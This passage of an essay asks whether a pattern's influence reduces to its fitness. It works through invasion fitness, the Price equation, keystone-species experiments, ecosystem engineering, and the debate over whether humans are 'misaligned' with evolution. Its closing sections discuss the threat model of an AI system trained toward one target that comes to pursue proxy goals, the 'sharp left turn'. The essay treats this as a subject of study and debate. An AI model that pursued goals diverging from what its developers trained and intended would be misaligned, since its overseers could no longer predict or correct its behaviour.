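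Unfaithful copying lowers influence even when fitness stays the same. If a type has m = 1.2 but 10% of its offspring are altered, the number of faithful copies grows by a factor of only 1.08 per generation. After 50 generations, one copy's influence on that number is about 47, compared with 9,100 if copying were perfect. A type with m = 1.1 that copies perfectly has more influence, at 117.

When organisms have two parents, it also matters whether the pattern is a gene or an organism. *Genetic weight of a mutant in a biparental Moran model* (Coron and Hénard, 2026) studies a population of constant size N in which one individual carries an extremely favorable mutation. Carriers never die until everyone has the mutation. At that point, all N individuals carry the founder's mutation, but the founder's total contribution to their genomes averages only about 2.26√N genomes' worth. In a population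 of a million, that is about 2,260 genomes' worth, or 0.2% of the total.

Early counts can mislead, as the swings in the rabbit table show, so the time horizon matters. The magazine Horizons reports that the researcher Erik Postma used human family trees to estimate people's genetic contributions over about ten generations. The number of grandchildren predicted these contributions most reliably. The number of children was also a reasonable guide, but was 30% less accurate in predicting differences between people.

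### Crowded populations

A population can't grow forever. At 20% growth per generation, a single bacterium would have more than 80 million descendants after 100 generations, and food or space would eventually run out. As a population becomes denser, each member leaves fewer surviving offspring, until the average falls to one.

Suppose N rabbits on an island leave 2N/(1 + N/1,000) rabbits in the next generation. On an almost empty island, each rabbit leaves nearly two. At the carrying capacity of 1,000 rabbits, each leaves exactly one and the population stays the same size. If someone then adds one rabbit, the next two generations have about 1,000.5 and 1,000.25 rabbits. The difference from 1,000 halves each generation, so after ten generations the extra rabbit's influence on the total is only about 0.001.

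Higher fertility makes the difference disappear even faster. If each rabbit could leave four young on an empty island, and the carrying capacity were still 1,000, the difference would shrink to a quarter of its size each generation. The more fertile type then has less influence on the total, the reverse of the original result.

The extra rabbit does have descendants, about one on average in each generation. They take places that other rabbits' descendants would have had, which changes the lineage's share of the population but not the total number of rabbits.

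Suppose we replace one of the 1,000 rabbits with a rabbit of a new type, which would leave 2.2 young on an empty island instead of 2. Crowding affects both types equally, so each generation multiplies the ratio of new rabbits to old ones by the new type's relative fitness, 2.2/2 = 1.1. If we ignore chance, this relative fitness determines the whole course of the takeover. The new type's share of the population reaches about 10% after 50 generations, half after 73 and 99% after 121.

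Chance matters most while the new type is rare. In the long run, its share will almost certainly be either 0 or 1, so its expected share is the probability that it takes over. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, this is about 0.18. Since the type would not exist without its founder, the founder's influence on the type's final share is also about 0.18. For an ordinary rabbit among 1,000 identical ones, the corresponding figure is 0.001, because each has the same chance of being the ancestor of all the rabbits that carry a given gene. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* shows that if the rabbits differ in age or location but not in type, each one's chance is proportional to its reproductive value.

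A type's share of a population doesn't measure the population's size, which can shrink toward extinction even as the type takes over. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* points out that models based on relative fitness set the population's size from outside, so no decline in fitness can make it fall. Relative fitness also can't be used to compare rabbits on one island with rabbits on another. Tracking a population's size and comparing separate populations both require absolute numbers.

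### Invasion fitness

Another way to deal with crowding is to consider a type while it is still rare. Its members then compete almost entirely with the established type, and adding one more hardly affects the others. Copies are again nearly independent, so the original derivation applies, as long as m describes reproduction in a world already full of competitors.

Invasion fitness measures growth under these conditions as the average of ln(N′/N), where N and N′ are the numbers of the rare type in successive years or generations. On the crowded island, the new type grows by a factor of 2.2/2 = 1.1, so its invasion fitness is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The established type has an invasion fitness of 0 because its numbers are constant. A type tends to spread if its invasion fitness is positive. While the new type remains rare, one founder's influence on the type's expected numbers after k generations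 is again 1.1ᵏ.

This growth must slow as the type becomes common. When the new rabbits have replaced the old ones, the population settles at 1,200, because 2.2/(1 + 1,200/1,000) = 1. Invasion fitness predicted that the new type would spread, but not how many rabbits there would be afterwards.

Averaging a logarithm also makes a difference when conditions vary. Suppose an annual plant faces a drought in half of all years. Each seed that germinates yields five new seeds in a good year and none in a drought. A dormant seed survives either kind of year with probability 0.9.

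If all the seeds of one type germinate, their number grows fivefold in a good year and falls to zero in a drought. When good years and droughts are equally likely, the average yearly factor is 2.5, so the expected number after ten years is about 9,500 for each original seed. If only half the seeds of a second type germinate, their number is multiplied by 2.95 in a good year and 0.45 in a drought. The average is 1.7, so the expected number after ten years is about 200. Measured by expected number, a seed of the first type has 47 times as much influence as a seed of the second. Yet its lineage will be extinct unless all ten years are good, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With five good years and five droughts, the second type's lineage ends up about four times its original size.

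Invasion fitness gives the common-sense answer here. It is positive (0.14) for the cautious type and minus infinity for the reckless one. The expected number is misleading because all the seeds suffer the same droughts. When individuals have independent luck, good and bad results largely cancel out in a big population, so its actual growth is close to the average, but shared luck does not cancel out. The reduction to mᵏ still holds for expected numbers, but in a variable environment m is no longer the kind of fitness that predicts which type will last.

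Even invasion fitness does not account for the risk that a small lineage will die out by chance. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares germination rates in a model of this kind. The rate most likely to take over the population is lower than the rate with the highest invasion fitness, because plants that germinate more readily fluctuate more in number.

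Takeover is also the wrong test when two types can each invade a population of the other, as aggressive and peaceful animals sometimes can. They then coexist, so the probability that one replaces the other reveals little about either. For such cases, the preprint proposes treating each type in turn as the invader, adding up the invading lineage's abundance from its introduction until it dies out, and comparing the two totals. This total could also be used as a feature for measuring influence. It would rise with the lineage's chance of becoming established, how long it lasts and how abundant it is.

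### The Price equation

Sometimes the feature of interest is an average, such as the weight of the rabbits on an island. In 1970 George Price published a general equation for how such averages change from one generation to the next. Let z be an individual's weight, w its number of offspring, and Δz the difference between the average weight of its offspring and its own. A bar denotes an average over the population. The average weight of the new generation is the sum of w(z + Δz) over all parents, divided by the total number of offspring. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives

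w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The selection term is the covariance, Cov(w, z), which is positive if heavier rabbits tend to have more offspring. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), is the average difference in weight between offspring and parents, counting each parent in proportion to its number of offspring.

Suppose that rabbits weighing 1, 2 and 3 kg have one, two and three young respectively, and that all the young end up 0.1 kg lighter than their parents. The covariance between weight and number of young is 2/3. Dividing it by the average of two young per rabbit gives an increase of 0.33 kg from selection. Transmission takes away 0.1 kg, so the average weight rises from 2 kg to 2.23 kg.

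Number of offspring appears in both the selection term and the transmission term of the Price equation, which has odd consequences. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals who don't reproduce, but whose offspring would differ greatly from them if they did. The transmission term is zero, because everyone who does reproduce has offspring like themselves. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version of the equation that puts all effects of fitness into the selection term. According to the 2012 paper, each version has advantages and disadvantages.

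The terms can also cancel. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes how selection often improves a trait while imperfect inheritance degrades it. When the two effects balance, the trait's average stays constant even though some individuals are still fitter than others.

What does this mean for the influence of one rabbit? If removing it and its young leaves the other rabbits' reproduction unchanged, its influence on the next generation's average weight is

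w/(W − w) × (weight of its young − average weight of all young)

where W is the total number of young. The 3 kg rabbit has three of the six young, and they average 2.9 kg. Its influence is 3/3 × (2.9 − 2.23), or +0.67 kg. The influence of the 2 kg rabbit is −0.17 kg, and that of the 1 kg rabbit is −0.27 kg. The 1 kg rabbit has fewer young than the 2 kg rabbit but changes the average more, because its young are more unusual. A very fertile rabbit whose young have exactly the average weight has no influence on that average at all.

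So influence on a trait does not reduce to fitness. Fitness determines how much weight an individual's offspring carry in the trait's average, while the trait they inherit determines the direction and much of the size of the change in that average. The Price equation separates these two factors in the same way for a whole population.

The simpler reduction returns if the trait is membership of a type. *The Price equation program* (2018) sets z to 1 for members of the type and 0 for everyone else, so the average of z is the type's share. If offspring always belong to their parents' type, the transmission term is zero. For a type with share p and fitness w₁, competing with a type with fitness w₂, the change in its share is

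p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)/w̄

If a type has a 10% advantage in fitness, its share of the population, p, rises by about 0.1 percentage points in one generation if it starts at 1%, and by 2.4 points if it starts at 50%. If all the rabbits are of one type, p(1 − p) is zero and selection changes nothing.

A trait can covary with fitness without affecting it. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* (2017), differences in women's age at first birth account for 15.9% of the variation in their lifetime contributions to population growth over 108 years. We can't infer from that figure what would have happened if someone had changed the age at which a particular woman had her first child. Similarly, heavy rabbits may have more young only because they live on better soil. The Price equation accounts for the change in average weight either way, but only an intervention would show whether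 weight affected the number of young.

The same accounting works for anything that leaves offspring. Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, apply the equation to a speculative theory in which universes produce new universes through black holes. These universes neither die nor compete for resources, so Gardner and Conlon conclude that selection requires only an association between fitness and traits that offspring inherit. They also show that when reproduction is partly random, the equation still holds with expected numbers of offspring in place of actual ones, provided the population is large enough for its average to be practically certain.

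*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the Price equation cannot be applied over many generations using averages alone, because each step depends on how the trait varies across the population. If one rabbit in a thousand is unusually heavy and fertile, its young barely change the average in the next generation, but its type may dominate the island after a hundred generations. Calculating influence that far ahead requires tracking the whole distribution of traits and the population's long-run growth rate.

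## The case that influence is more than fitness

Two kinds of rabbit could multiply at the same rate and still have quite different effects on an island, if one eats tree seedlings and the other doesn't. Counting descendants doesn't measure this difference, which matters for almost any feature of the island other than the number of rabbits.

### Three ways to change a feature

A pattern can change a feature through its own numbers, through the numbers of other species, or through the non-living environment, such as soil, water and air. Suppose the feature is the amount of carbon on an island. Fifty years after a pair of rabbits arrives, there is 1 tonne more carbon in rabbits, 20 tonnes less in plants and 50 tonnes less in the soil, because soil has washed away where plants no longer hold it. The pair's influence on the island's carbon is 1 − 20 − 50 = −69 tonnes. Only the 1 tonne reflects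 the rabbits' success at reproducing.

Fitness contributes to the other losses too, because more rabbits eat more plants. But the loss of soil also depends on what each rabbit eats, how fast the plants grow back and how steep the hills are.

For any numerical feature v, let N stand for the pattern's own numbers, M for the numbers of other species and E for the non-living environment. A subscript 1 means the value with the pattern, and 0 the value without it. The influence v(N₁, M₁, E₁) − v(N₀, M₀, E₀) is then the sum of three changes:

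- own numbers: v(N₁, M₀, E₀) − v(N₀, M₀, E₀)
- other species: v(N₁, M₁, E₀) − v(N₁, M₀, E₀)
- environment: v(N₁, M₁, E₁) − v(N₁, M₁, E₀)

The order of the steps doesn't affect the result in the carbon example, but it can in others. Suppose a hillside collapses only if rabbits have both killed the plants whose roots held it and dug burrows that let in the rain. Neither change alone causes the collapse, so the formula attributes all of it to whichever change comes last. In either order, the number of rabbits contributes nothing directly.

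### Paine's starfish

The classic evidence that a species can have a far larger effect than expected from its numbers comes from a rocky shore at Mukkaw Bay, in Washington State. In *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, Paine (1966) kept a strip of shore about eight meters long and two meters high free of the predatory starfish *Pisaster ochraceus*, starting in June 1963. He left an adjacent strip alone as a control and counted the larger animals and seaweeds on both.

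By September, barnacles had taken 60 to 80% of the available space on the cleared strip. By the following June, mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the seaweeds were disappearing for lack of space, and the chitons and larger limpets, which graze on the rock, had left. The number of species fell from 15 to eight, while the control strip looked the same. Anemones became scarcer, and the mussels displaced a sponge and the sea slug that fed on it. The starfish eats none of these three, but it had been protecting them by eating the species that would otherwise have covered the rock.

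A small predatory snail was among the animals that did well, and its density on the cleared strip rose 10- to 20-fold. Paine saw no effect of the snails on the number of species, though he thought they had slowed the mussels' advance. A snail attacks one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell attached to the rock, whereas a starfish can remove 20 to 60 barnacles at once and leave bare rock for other species to settle on.

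Fitness can't explain this contrast. In a stable community, starfish, snails and mussels all have an average absolute fitness of 1, and relative fitness doesn't compare one species with another.

Paine also compared food webs on three coasts. The one in the northern Gulf of California had 45 species and a large predatory starfish, while the one in Costa Rica had eight species and no starfish. But the coasts also differ in temperature and much else. Paine's removal of starfish is far better evidence of their influence because it was an intervention, even though he did it on only one strip of shore.

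### Which species one counts

The drop from 15 species to eight covers only those that live on the rock itself. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, point out that a thick mussel bed shelters many other species. On Tatoosh Island, off the same coast, they put the total at about 45 species where starfish keep the mussels away and more than 300 where mussel beds form. Removing starfish therefore reduces the number of species living on the rock but increases the total number.

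The figure of 300 comes from 54 samples that Suchanek took at four sites and three heights on the shore, so some of the difference may reflect how widely he searched. But the difference is large enough that its direction is probably right. Paine had said that he had no data on the tiny animals living among the mussels, but most people who cite him leave out this caveat.

Since 2013, a wasting disease has removed starfish on a much larger scale than Paine did. Oregon State University's *As ochre sea star 'baby boomers' grow up* reports on eight locations that researchers followed for 23 years. Starfish numbers fell by as much as 84% in 2014, after which the number of young starfish settling on the shore rose by 8,000%. The starfish have since recovered, and at three-quarters of the sites they eat mussels as they did before. Around Monterey, California, the loss of starfish left more mussels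 for sea otters to eat, and The Wildlife Society reports that otter numbers rose. A marine heatwave struck in the same period, so the effects of losing starfish are harder to isolate than in Paine's experiment.

### Effect in proportion to abundance

If abundance determined influence, a species that made up 5% of a community would have about 5% of the effect. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, devised an index to test this, which they call community importance:

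CI = (t_N − t_D)/t_N × 1/p

Here t_N is a trait of the community with the species present, such as the number of species or the rate of plant growth, and t_D is the same trait after the species is removed. p is the species' abundance before removal, usually its mass divided by the total mass of all the other species. An index of 1 or −1 means the species' effect is proportional to its abundance. A keystone species must have both an index much further from zero and a large total effect.

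Suppose that the starfish made up 2% of the living mass on the shore, a figure invented for illustration. With the counts from the rock surface, their index is (15 − 8)/15 ÷ 0.02, or about 23. With the counts that include the mussel beds' inhabitants, it is (45 − 300)/45 ÷ 0.02, or about −283. The sign changes because the two counts measure different features. The second figure is so large partly because the index divides by the feature's value with the species present. Removing a species can lower that value by at most 100% but can raise it without limit.

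Power and colleagues cite three sets of field experiments on animals grazing young kelp, praying mantises in an old field, and predators of animals in mudflats and mussel beds. In each set, most effects were close to zero and a few were strong. One would expect this if influence depended heavily on what a species does, though the experiments cover only a few small groups of species.

The requirement that the total effect be large rules out trivial cases. Power and colleagues imagine a virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. Its effect could be enormous relative to its tiny mass and still not matter to anything else on the savannah. A distemper virus that kills lions might meet the requirement. Trees have a huge influence on a forest, but their index is near 1 because they make up most of its mass. A high index therefore shows that a species has more influence than its abundance would explain,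 not that its total influence is large.

These experiments remove whole populations, but the essay's definition concerns a single small pattern. The ecologist Anne Salomon draws this distinction in Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on 'Keystone Species'*, saying that removing one salmon from a river makes little difference, but removing one starfish from a patch of shore makes a big one.

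### Waves, substitutes and doubts about keystones

This effect depends on where the starfish live. In later experiments in Oregon, they controlled the mussels on headlands exposed to waves but had little or no effect in sheltered places, sometimes only tens of meters away. Power and colleagues explain that few young mussels arrived in the sheltered areas, and at one site drifting sand buried and killed the mussels anyway. So we could not determine a starfish's influence from even a complete description of the animal, including its fitness.

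Influence also depends on whether another species can take over the same role. Large fruit bats are probably not keystones on South Pacific islands where big fruit-eating birds survive. On islands where people have wiped out the birds, the bats may be the only animals left that can carry large seeds. Substitutes may explain a result about microbes reported in Quanta Magazine. Yang-Yu Liu and his colleagues trained a model to predict how microbial communities in the gut, mouth, soil and coral would change if each species disappeared. No species scored much above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu thinks many of the microbes do the same jobs, though nobody has confirmed the predictions by removing species from a human gut.

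Slow effects are easy to miss. Kangaroo rats in the American desert seemed unimportant until researchers had kept them out of experimental plots for more than ten years, and by then the funding had ended.

Cottee-Jones and Whittaker (2012), in *The keystone species concept*, doubt that the label "keystone" has a clear meaning. They object that Paine didn't repeat his removal experiment or remove other species for comparison, and that nobody has set a threshold for the index. The index divides by a species' share of its community's mass, which is tiny for most species, so nearly every top predator would count as a keystone. They also show how one of Paine's examples failed. He had suggested that the triton, a large snail, protected the Great Barrier Reef by eating a coral-eating starfish. But a triton eats only about one of these starfish a week, and starfish outbreaks continued after Australia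 protected the snails in 1969.

By 2023, researchers had called at least 230 species keystones. Bruce Menge, a former student of Paine's who led the Oregon experiments, complains in Quanta Magazine that anyone is free to call their species a keystone. These are good reasons to distrust the label, but they don't show that species affect their communities roughly in proportion to their abundance, and the removal experiments indicate otherwise.

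### Ponds, burrows and soil

Some species have their largest effects on things that aren't alive. Ecologists call these species ecosystem engineers. Beavers flood forests and meadows, and the tunnels of gophers and leafcutter ants channel water through hillsides. In the Negev Desert, snails feed on lichens that grow inside rocks, and Power and colleagues describe how this grazing breaks down the rock and creates soil.

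Such changes can outlast the animal and its descendants. Suppose that in each generation every member of a lineage changes the environment by c units, such as hectares of pond, and that a proportion r of the accumulated change survives to the next generation. If each member leaves m offspring on average, the founder's influence on the environment after k generations is

c(rᵏ + m rᵏ⁻¹ + m² rᵏ⁻² + … + mᵏ) = c(mᵏ⁺¹ − rᵏ⁺¹)/(m − r)

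A sterile beaver has no offspring, so m = 0 and its influence after k generations is c rᵏ. If it makes one hectare of pond (c = 1) and 90% of the pond remains from each generation to the next (r = 0.9), about 0.35 hectares remain after ten generations.

The formula also shows when fitness determines which type has more influence. Suppose one type has m = 1.1 and c = 1, and a less fertile type has m = 1.05 and c = 10. After 20 generations, a founder of the less fertile type has made about 178 hectares of pond, compared with 36 for a founder of the more fertile type. After 100 generations, the less fertile type's total is about 9,200 hectares and the more fertile type's is about 76,000. If growth is unlimited, the lineage that multiplies faster will always end up with more influence on the environment, whatever each member does.

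Once crowding holds a population at N members, however, the total change settles at cN/(1 − r), which no longer includes m. Two species with populations of 1,000 can then differ tenfold in their effect on the landscape because one builds ten times as much.

Ecosystem engineering becomes niche construction when the altered environment changes which traits selection favors. A beaver's pond favors beavers that swim well and changes the conditions for fish, insects and willows. In their 2003 book *Niche Construction*, John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman argue that evolutionary theory has neglected this process. Offspring inherit a modified environment as well as genes, and a species can alter the evolution of other species with which it never exchanges genes.

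### How cyanobacteria changed the air

Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no free oxygen. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago and now makes up 21% of the atmosphere. Plants and algae produce much of it today, using structures that descend from cyanobacteria their ancestors engulfed. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes alive when it first built up, but it also formed the ozone layer and allowed large animals to evolve.

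Fitness was clearly part of the cause, since a few cyanobacteria could not have produced enough oxygen to change the air of a whole planet. But the change also depended on their chemistry. Other bacteria photosynthesize without splitting water and release no oxygen. If one of them had multiplied just as successfully, the air would have stayed as it was.

The same chemistry also helped cyanobacteria spread, because water is available in far more places than the hydrogen sulfide that some other bacteria use. Influence and reproductive success had a common cause here, which does not mean that one reduces to the other.

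Even so, the effect depended on geology. Many researchers think that cyanobacteria were producing oxygen long before it accumulated, because iron and volcanic gases kept absorbing it. Researchers still dispute how long this delay lasted. During it, the microbes had little influence on the air, however well they reproduced.

### Does standard theory already include these effects?

Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that a gene's effects extend beyond the body. A beaver's dam is as much a product of the beaver's genes as its teeth are, because genes for better dams help beavers survive and so become more common. On this view, ordinary natural selection already explains how organisms come to alter their surroundings.

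Dawkins counted an effect on the world as part of a gene's extended phenotype only if differences in the effect alter that gene's own chances of being copied. In a 2004 reply to supporters of niche construction, he complained that they failed to distinguish such effects from mere by-products, which he preferred to call "niche changing".

Under this test, atmospheric oxygen is a by-product. A mutant that released slightly more of it would change the air for its rivals as much as for itself, so it would gain no advantage. Dawkins's limit makes sense for a theory of adaptation, which has to explain why dams look designed for a purpose, but it excludes the effects that make influence differ from fitness. Standard theory can describe these effects and explain how they alter selection later on, but it gives no reason to count them in the fitness of the organisms that cause them.

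### Could a broader fitness include influence?

Some biologists and philosophers have proposed broader definitions of fitness. Leigh Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution* (1976), measured it by the energy that organisms control. A grove of quaking aspen can be a single root system with thousands of trunks, and it is unclear whether a new trunk is an offspring or growth. In a 2008 paper, the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard used such cases to argue that fitness is the capacity of a lineage to persist. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle suggested in 2014 that selection can act through survival alone, because among things that never reproduce, the ones that last longest have the most time to acquire more traits that help them last.

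These definitions make testable predictions. For instance, one can check whether aspen groves with more trunks survive more fires. But neither persistence nor energy predicts influence very well. The identical rabbits in the essay's example persist forever without changing anything, and a virus can transform a continent in a year and then die out. Paine wrote in 1969 that keystone species may be "unimportant as energy transformers" (quoted by Cottee-Jones and Whittaker). Removing the starfish he studied increased the total mass of living things on the rock.

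One could go further and define fitness as an organism's total effect on the world. Influence would then reduce to fitness in every case, but only because the two words meant the same thing. We would have to remove the starfish to find out how fit they were, so their fitness could not help us predict what removing them would do. The definition of fitness as the actual number of offspring had the same fault. A broader definition is useful only if we can measure fitness without first measuring the effects it is meant to explain. Persistence and energy can both be measured this way, which is why we can tell that influence does not reduce to them.

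### Evolutionary success and impact

Perhaps fitness and influence are both aspects of a more general kind of evolutionary success. In *Evolutionary Success*, McShea (2023) lists many candidates for what evolution tends to promote, including body size, resistance to extinction, energy use, complexity and the ability to control the environment. Biologists have documented a quantitative trend across the whole history of life for only three of them: body size, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, and the number of levels of parts within wholes.

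McShea doubts that anyone will combine these measures into one. Some have no direct connection with natural selection, since parts of an organism and lineages tend to become more different from each other just because accidental changes accumulate. The measures also conflict, for example when a species' complexity makes it prone to extinction. Without an agreed way to weight them, we can say only that a lineage is very successful by one measure and hardly successful by another.

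McShea's chapter discusses impact only in an analogy with tennis. Venus Williams changed the game by inspiring people of color to take it up, and she went on inspiring them when she was winning less often. Measured by impact, her success has "no necessary relationship to winning". The closest biological measure on his list is the ability to control the environment, but this is narrower than influence, because cyanobacteria changed the air without controlling it.

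His most useful advice for this question is to choose a standard and keep to it. He warns against praising a species for growing in number and then also praising it when it limits its numbers. The same mistake can make the case for reducing influence to fitness look stronger than it is. Someone who measures a rabbit's fitness by its young and a beaver's by its dams will find that fitness always matches influence, but only because they changed the standard between animals.

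### Which features break the reduction

When two types differ only in number, fitness still ranks their influence on many features. If two strains of rabbit eat the same plants in the same amounts, the strain that multiplies faster will remove more grass while both are spreading. How much grass each strain removes also depends on how much each rabbit eats.

The ranking fails for features that depend on differences in what each individual does, such as soil depth or the oxygen in the air. For features that depend on competition between other species, fitness doesn't even determine the direction of the effect, as shown by the two ways of counting species on the starfish's shore. An organism may need no descendants to influence features that stay changed. A bird that carries one seed to a bare island and dies there without young has a fitness of zero, but a century later the island may be covered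 in forest because of the bird.

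## How humans score on fitness and on influence

People who write about AI safety disagree about whether human evolution is an example of misalignment, and much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Some point to the size of the human population and conclude that evolution succeeded spectacularly. Others point to contraception and the shortage of sperm donors and conclude that humans stopped pursuing what evolution selected for.

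### The case that people don't pursue fitness

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) imagines someone offering to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as well as those atoms can. A creature that cared only about its inclusive genetic fitness would think this was one of the best offers it could get, but most people would be horrified. In a milder version, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that better serves the same functions, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. You would remain just as attractive to mates, so you couldn't refuse on those grounds.

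Soares hopes everyone can agree that people trade fitness off against other things. More controversially, he claims that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. The obvious objection is that people want and love children. Soares replies that you would probably still love your children if they gave up their genomes, and that such gaps between a value and what selection favored widen as a mind gains more options.

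This comparison goes back at least to *Thou Art Godshatter*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes agents who care only about genetic fitness. They never have sex with birth control, and they stop eating candy as soon as it harms their chances of reproducing. Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" (title as listed in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*).

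*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, explains how the gap arises. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct. A squirrel that hoarded nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could do that. Selection therefore favored the instinct. Similarly, sweetness used to go with nutrition, and nutrition with reproduction, so the human liking for sugar served as a proxy for a proxy. Now that people can manufacture sweets, the same liking can harm their health.

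Another page of the supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, answers the objection about children. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that is good for children but sacrifices their DNA, and predict that nearly all parents would eventually accept it if it were cheap and reliable. They conclude that people like having children and families, and don't care about propagating DNA.

A 2026 reply, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, objects that selection doesn't favor the DNA molecule as such. An organism could make several extra copies of its genome in every cell using few resources, but this would not make it fitter. Selection favors traits that offspring inherit, whatever material carries them, so parents who want children like themselves want something close to what selection favors. This answers the thought experiment about DNA well, but it doesn't address the observation that many people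 choose to have few children or none.

### Counting people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that the final score matters, regardless of what people think or want. He measures evolutionary success by something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. The estimate is plausible as a comparison of population sizes, since there are more than eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

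For Cannell, a real failure would have meant extinction. If intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, archaeologists might have found ruined cities built by elephants or dinosaurs that became intelligent and then stopped breeding, but they have found none. This is weak evidence, because there would also be no ruins if such intelligence had hardly ever evolved. Cannell himself points out that we would not be here to notice if our own ancestors had died out this way.

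Critics replied that natural selection doesn't maximize numbers. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than other members of their species, but each copy of the gene makes life slightly harder for everyone. Selection spreads the gene through the whole species, even though each individual then leaves only 0.9 offspring on average. After 50 more generations, the population is about 0.5% of its former size. A gene with the opposite effects would make the species more numerous, but selection would eliminate it.

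Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, where a gene like this is a handicap. His critics accept that such selection exists but think it shaped humans far less than competition between genes within the species did. A reader of *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* considers the growth of a whole population a matter for ecology more than for evolutionary theory. Human numbers rose when people learned to farm and prevent disease, but this growth does not by itself show that selection favored any particular human gene.

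Headcount is also only one way to compare species. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* notes that the ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter communis* has about 10²⁸ members, so humans are rare by comparison. Trees come first by mass, and algae and grasses by energy flow. One reader, looking for a measure that would put humans first, proposed counting all the energy a species controls, including the output of power stations and the fuel in cars. Humans do come first by that measure.

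### The chances people pass up

Cannell debated a critic who writes as TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre argued that the relevant process is the selection that shaped the human lineage, which at every step promoted genes that became more common relative to their rivals. Today many people know how to spread their genes much further but choose not to. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children use contraception. On this view, we should compare the fitness people achieve with the fitness available to them.

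Humans may have far fewer children than they could. Ben Pace, in a reply to Soares, put the historical limit for one woman at about 50 children. He suggested that with egg donation and surrogacy, many women could have 50 to 100, and a few could have tens of thousands. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that a woman who tried this would face a fierce backlash, and her children might be shunned. She also knows people who make all their major decisions around having children. She thinks humans pursue fitness moderately well in an environment that has changed too fast for them.

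Her first objection shows that available fitness is hard to calculate. It also depends on what everyone else does. One man who donates sperm wherever he can may have hundreds of children because he has little competition. If all men did the same, the average man would have no more children than before, since there would be no more mothers.

Cannell didn't think missed chances mattered. In many species most individuals never reproduce, and selection depends on some of them failing to. Whether someone died young or decided against children makes no difference to the next generation's genes. TekhneMakre answered, correctly, that it does make a difference to what we can learn about the person's aims. We can't tell whether a woman who died at 15 wanted a large family, but a woman who could have had six children and chose to have none probably didn't.

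Although people miss chances to have children, a stronger desire for them might not have produced more people. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that people with weaker reproductive drives had more time for communities and inventions, which eventually allowed the population to grow rapidly. One reader doubted that anyone could test this and preferred to judge by present birth rates, which are "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum".

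TekhneMakre expects the growth in the amount of human DNA to be temporary, because technology is useful for almost any goal and people have used it to multiply only in the course of pursuing other goals. Cannell objects that a predicted failure isn't evidence that evolution has failed.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Perhaps both sides are wrong to treat fitness as something evolution aimed at. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness measures how intense selection is. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

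When soot blackened English cities, birds found pale peppered moths more easily, and dark ones became common. When the air cleared, pale moths returned. Selection favored opposite colors at different times, though one could say that it increased fitness throughout. Similarly, a breeder who keeps only the palest moths is breeding for paleness. The gene for paleness has high fitness, which shows how strongly she is selecting for it, but it would be strange to say that she is breeding for fitness.

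If this is correct, selection favored a mixture of desires in humans, for sex, children, status, food and much else, rather than a single goal that they later abandoned. People still have those desires. Even before contraception, a desire for sex was not enough to ensure surviving descendants, because parents in some societies limited the size of their families by infanticide or neglect.

The argument rules out one way of describing the human case, but much of the original worry remains. Dark color in a sooty city and pale color in a clean one both helped moths leave descendants. Fitness is a useful summary of what the two have in common, even if nothing aimed at it. And desires that once reliably led to descendants can stop doing so when circumstances change, whether or not selection had a single target.

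TekhneMakre reached a similar position by the end of the debate with Cannell. Evolution doesn't plan, so it has no goals for the long-run future that humans could thwart. TekhneMakre therefore called an agent values-misaligned if it thwarts the goals of another agent that made it, and selection-misaligned if it tries to achieve something other than what a process selected it for. Humans can't be values-misaligned with evolution, but TekhneMakre considers them selection-misaligned with the process that shaped their lineage. This is the most defensible form of the claim because it depends only on what selection favored and what people try to do.

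### How closely training resembles evolution

Even if humans are selection-misaligned, AI systems might not be. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution had an unusual structure that AI developers don't copy. Selection shapes brains only through DNA, as Hubinger and colleagues noted, and each brain then learns for a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Most of what the brain learned is lost when it dies.

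People form their values during those lifetimes, when selection can't intervene. Pope therefore treats an ancient forager and a modern office worker as two systems trained separately on different experiences, rather than one system that was trained in one environment and then behaved differently in another. They are like two agents in the maze example, one trained with red doors and the other with blue doors, and we wouldn't expect those agents to seek the same things.

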